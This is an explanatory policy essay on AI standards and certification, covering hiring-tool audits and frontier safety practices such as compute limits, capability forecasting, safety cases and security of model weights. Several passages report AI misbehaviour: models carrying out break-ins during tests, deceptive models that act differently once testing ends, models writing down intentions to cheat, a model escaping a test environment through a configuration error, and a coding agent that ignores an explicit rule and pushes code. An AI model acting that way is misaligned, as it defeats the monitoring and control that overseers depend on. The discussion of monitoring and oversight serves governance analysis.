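Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, choose controls from a list and justify any it leaves out, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems found.

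The standard is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. Customers can make it compulsory in practice by writing it into contracts. Certification bodies already issue certificates, which typically last three years with yearly checks. A certificate covers how the organisation works, not how well a particular product performs, so the retailer could not infer from it that a CV-ranking tool was fair.

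Outsiders cannot yet tell how much the certificates help. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, but its models still carried out break-ins during tests. One company's failure does not show whether certified companies do better on average, but it does illustrate the limits of a general management standard.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The European standards could have far more legal effect. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then show for itself that its approach meets those requirements.

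The Commission's request for standards under the AI Act covers high-risk systems. The planned standards deal with risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same presumption of conformity. That standard lets an organisation manage risk in light of its own objectives, whereas the AI Act aims to protect the health, safety and rights of other people. The European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate quality management standard and opened it to public comment in October 2025.

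The bodies writing the core standards aimed to finish them by the end of 2026. The work was still behind schedule in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of the delay. A standard could specify how the CV-screening firm should measure accuracy for each group and what it should record. It is less likely to set a maximum gap between younger and older applicants, because the acceptable gap depends on the job and is partly a political question. Evidence on harm will be available only after companies have worked under the standards for some time.

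Frontier developers get little from this set of standards. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, they can use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties.

### What the standards cost a small firm

Cost is an obvious objection to using the same standards for everyone. Suppose an outside audit costs €30,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a CV-screening firm with a turnover of €4 million would spend 0.75% of its turnover on one audit. If each of the firm's 300 customers had to commission a separate audit, the total would be €9 million, more than twice the firm's turnover.

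New York lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which would cut the cost in this example to €100 per customer. Pooling can also produce better statistics, because a shop with 20 applicants in a group can't calculate a meaningful ratio by itself. But a shop may then publish an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

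A sensible compromise would have the vendor commission one shared audit and large employers add their own figures. Small employers would rely on the shared audit and keep simple records so that somebody could investigate a complaint.

### Audits that exist only on paper

Companies can meet a standard without learning anything from it. New York allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used randomly generated applicant scores, which show nothing about the tool. Another auditor marked tools as "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and none of its published audits recorded a failure.

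Part of the cause is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Frontier developers that hire their own evaluators are similarly tempted to choose friendly ones. Public bodies can have a similar problem. A state audit in 2026 criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

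Gerchick and colleagues suggest some inexpensive remedies. Employers would send all their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and in one format. Employers could no longer overwrite last year's results with this year's, as some did. Researchers could notice when several employers published identical numbers, though careless audits would still be inaccurate.

### Tests of a model and systems in use

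Even an honest audit may not measure a hiring tool's effect on applicants. For tools that give scores, New York's audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely interview half of all applicants, so an audit using the employer's actual cutoff could give a different result.

Suppose an employer's tool scores two equally large groups of applicants. Both sets of scores are bell-shaped with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the overall median, so a cutoff there gives an impact ratio of 0.85, and the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the employer uses the same tool on the same applicants but interviews only the top 5%, it will select about 6.1% of the higher-scoring group and 4.0% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

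The result of a frontier model test can apply to many uses. If a model with good tools and no safeguards can't help novices with a dangerous task, a product built on it probably can't either. The test therefore gives a rough upper limit on the help such products can provide, at least until somebody improves the model or its tools. Fairness has no such limit because it depends on how each employer uses the hiring tool, so the hiring audit has to use data from real decisions. The frontier test is most useful before any real use begins.

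The same four standards may also need different legal forms. Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but need a more capable regulator. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mainly with principles under close supervision. They assume, among other things, that many safety practices are still new and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

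A small CV-screening firm would be better off with a short list of exact requirements, because it can't afford lawyers to interpret the word "appropriate" and employers have calculated selection rates for decades. New York City's law specified the calculation exactly, but it let employers decide whether the law applied to them and what to do about a bad result. A better law would cover every tool that ranks or filters applicants, however much weight the recruiter claims to give it. It would also require employers to investigate whenever one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the group selected most often.

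## Safety standards that suit only frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues also listed five practices that they thought frontier models in particular might need. Developers would avoid large jumps in capability, use the best available alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as intended), forecast a model's abilities before training it, set up internal governance of risks, and secure the model with state-of-the-art protections. In 2023 these were examples of what standards bodies might develop. By December 2026 most of them have some basis in law, though usually a loose one. The EU column below describes the voluntary code of practice.

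| Practice | EU code for systemic-risk models | State frontier acts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid large jumps | No limit | No limit |
| Best alignment techniques | Must assess and reduce the risk of losing control; no set technique | Safety plan must cover models that evade oversight during internal use |
| Forecast before training | Must estimate when models will reach a higher risk tier | Not required |
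| Internal governance | Must assign responsibility for risk across the company | Safety plan must describe it |
| Security | Minimum standard | Safety plan must describe it |

### Avoiding large jumps

A developer designs its tests and safeguards around the models it already has. If the next model is only slightly more capable, test results from the last one are a fair guide, and a weakening safeguard will probably show small failures before large ones. After a big jump in capability, a model could have several dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared a test for.

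Anderljung and colleagues suggested measuring a jump against the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose that model took 5 × 10^25 operations and a rule allows a fourfold step. Without the adjustment, the next model could use 2 × 10^26. If algorithms have become three times as efficient, the limit falls to about 6.7 × 10^25. If they have become six times as efficient, it falls to about 3.3 × 10^25, less than the earlier model used. The limit therefore depends as much on the efficiency estimate as on the multiple, and developers know far more about algorithmic efficiency than regulators do.

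The rule would serve little purpose for ordinary AI. A CV-ranking tool that suddenly became much more accurate would still only rank CVs. A small firm that raised its training compute a thousandfold, from 10^20 to 10^23 operations, would be working at a scale that larger developers explored years ago.

The pace of progress has made this practice more urgent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence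 interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Training compute had not grown faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but called that figure very uncertain. A limit only on jumps in compute would have missed this kind of acceleration.

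METR also cautioned that the index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR relies on Anthropic for access.

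### Anthropic's slowdown

Anthropic has gone further than any law in slowing its own development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the original training run) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable models, so that researchers can examine it first.

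Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly five weeks apart. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about 40% of the time before the next one was finished. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, one or two newer models would already exist by the time researchers could use each one.

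The training delay may slow Anthropic by less than six weeks, because its smaller research projects continue. The company is using the time to improve its defences before it has a more dangerous model to protect, which may do more good than the slowdown itself.

Outsiders also cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter piece, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The author still believes the company postponed something, because its stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The 14-day wait has a looser boundary because it exempts alignment and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

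### Using the best alignment techniques

Anderljung and colleagues wanted alignment methods that could guard against "situationally aware and deceptive" models. Such a model could tell a test from real use, behave well in the test and act differently afterwards. More testing of the same kind would not expose it, so developers have to shape what the model learns during training and keep other ways of checking on it.

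One way to monitor a model is to read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, and the company now measures this during training as well as before release. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic checks the effects of significant new algorithms on safety and monitoring before it builds them into training.

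A bank's credit model outputs one number and cannot detect when it is being tested. The bank can choose a bad target or bad data, but it cannot end up with a deceptive model. The CV-screening firm uses a language model, but it did not train the model and usually cannot inspect it. The firm could not meet a duty to align the model, so it depends on whatever alignment work the developer did.

"State of the art" is also a weak test for frontier developers, because a company could use the best available methods and still have a deceptive model. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it is developing a model, so at that stage it depends on isolation and monitoring.

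### Forecasting abilities before training

Forecasting lets a developer prepare for a dangerous ability before a model has it. The developer trains small versions of the planned model, tests them, and extends the trend. Suppose the full run will take 10^26 operations. The developer trains versions with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, which together use about 11% as much compute, and tests them on a set of hacking tasks. The three versions succeed on 2%, 6% and 16% of the tasks. The odds of success roughly triple with each tenfold increase in compute, so the full model should succeed on about 36%. If the developer has decided that a success rate above 25% requires stronger protection against theft, it would have to put that protection in place before starting the full run.

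Forecasting how a model will perform before training it would not help a bank, which can train a credit model in an hour and then test it. Such a forecast is worth making only when training is very expensive or the finished model could be dangerous before anyone has tested it.

The method has limits even at the frontier. Some skills appear abruptly as models grow, and later reinforcement learning can add abilities that the small versions never had. Forecasts of overall progress have also been wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

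Forecasters can at least test their methods on past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to older results and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A regulator could ask developers to record what they forecast for each model and what they later found. The EU code comes closest to this, but it concerns when a company will reach a risk tier, not the abilities of one planned model.

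OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already requires safeguards during development for systems with Critical capability. Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally.

### Governing risk inside the company

Under risk governance, someone other than the people training a model decides whether it is safe to continue, because those people usually want to finish and release it. Anderljung and colleagues borrowed the idea from enterprise risk management, in which large companies often have internal auditors who report to the board rather than to the teams they examine.

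OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular step. To justify letting employees use a new model, OpenAI might argue that the model can reach only the systems it needs and that monitors would catch any attempt to go further, and provide test results for each claim. If a tester then got past the monitors, reviewers would know which part of the argument had failed. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

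The weakness is that the company still judges its own argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. After the November findings, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

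Embedded evaluators are one remedy. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that such access has turned out narrower than companies promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He also criticises Anthropic for keeping its own safety policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. If the stricter promises are only in the policy, California may be unable to fine the company under the act's framework rules for breaking them.

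Other industries already use many of these practices. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance calling for people independent of a model's developers to check it. So internal governance suits ordinary AI better than the 2023 list implies, at least in large organisations. A CV-screening firm with 12 employees cannot staff an independent audit department, and it has no training run that a board committee might need to stop.

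### Securing the model

Security for a frontier model has to stop people from stealing its weights and stop the model itself from leaving the developer's systems. The weights are attractive to thieves because the training run that produced them may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a two-terabyte file. Copying it over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits a second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives staff time to notice.

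Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and replacing some outside software with its own. The EU code sets a lower standard. It requires developers only to withstand attacks by a team with a budget of up to €1 million, and a foreign intelligence service could spend far more.

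Containing the model became a practical problem in 2026, after models escaped from test environments. In September, a model used a configuration error to get online, and OpenAI paused training for the rest of the month. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, using stored web pages and simulated websites instead. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new arrangement, and it monitors all internal uses in which a frontier model can operate tools.

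Most ordinary AI firms have no secret model weights to protect. The CV-screening firm either pays for access to another company's model or runs one that anyone can download. Thieves would more likely target its applicants' personal data, which privacy law already requires the firm to protect.

### Which practices could spread to ordinary AI

Anderljung and colleagues expected frontier standards to become more precise and demanding, and so to diverge from other AI standards. Events since then mostly support that forecast. No hiring or credit law requires anything like a 14-day research wait, or training cut off from the internet. But they forecast how the standards would change, and the models covered by ordinary rules are changing too.

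Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models are seldom more than a year behind them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has a Critical cyber rating, in September 2026. If Chinese models are six months to a year behind in hacking skills, a downloadable model with similar abilities could exist between March and September 2027. It could take longer, because a developer that is six months behind overall may be further behind in a particular skill.

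If the CV-screening firm then builds an agent on that model and lets it log in to employers' recruitment databases to collect applications, the firm would have good reason to control what the agent can do, though not to protect the weights, which are already public. It could give the agent access only to the records it needs, log its actions, stop it automatically when it tries anything else, and name an employee with authority to switch it off.

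These measures need not be expensive, but the firm has to enforce them in software. The Tech Trenches newsletter, whose writer uses coding agents every day, describes an agent that twice ignored a rule written in capitals and sent code to a shared repository. A more capable agent could do much more damage with the same freedom.

Of the frontier safety standards, controls on agents and clear responsibility for risk are the most likely to apply to ordinary companies. These companies will get alignment mainly through the models they buy, although anyone who retrains an open-weight model can weaken its alignment. Limits on jumps from one model to the next and forecasts made before training should apply only to frontier models, because they guard against abilities that no earlier model has had. By the time an ordinary company uses such a model, other people will have spent months finding out what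 it can do.

Current law is poorly suited to extending the controls. The EU's high-risk rules will require logs, human oversight and resistance to attack, but only for listed uses and regulated products. They would cover the screening agent because it works in recruitment, but not the same agent booking deliveries for a furniture shop, even though it could break into the same systems. A rule for ordinary companies would work better if it depended on which systems an agent can reach and how capable it is, as well as the job it does.
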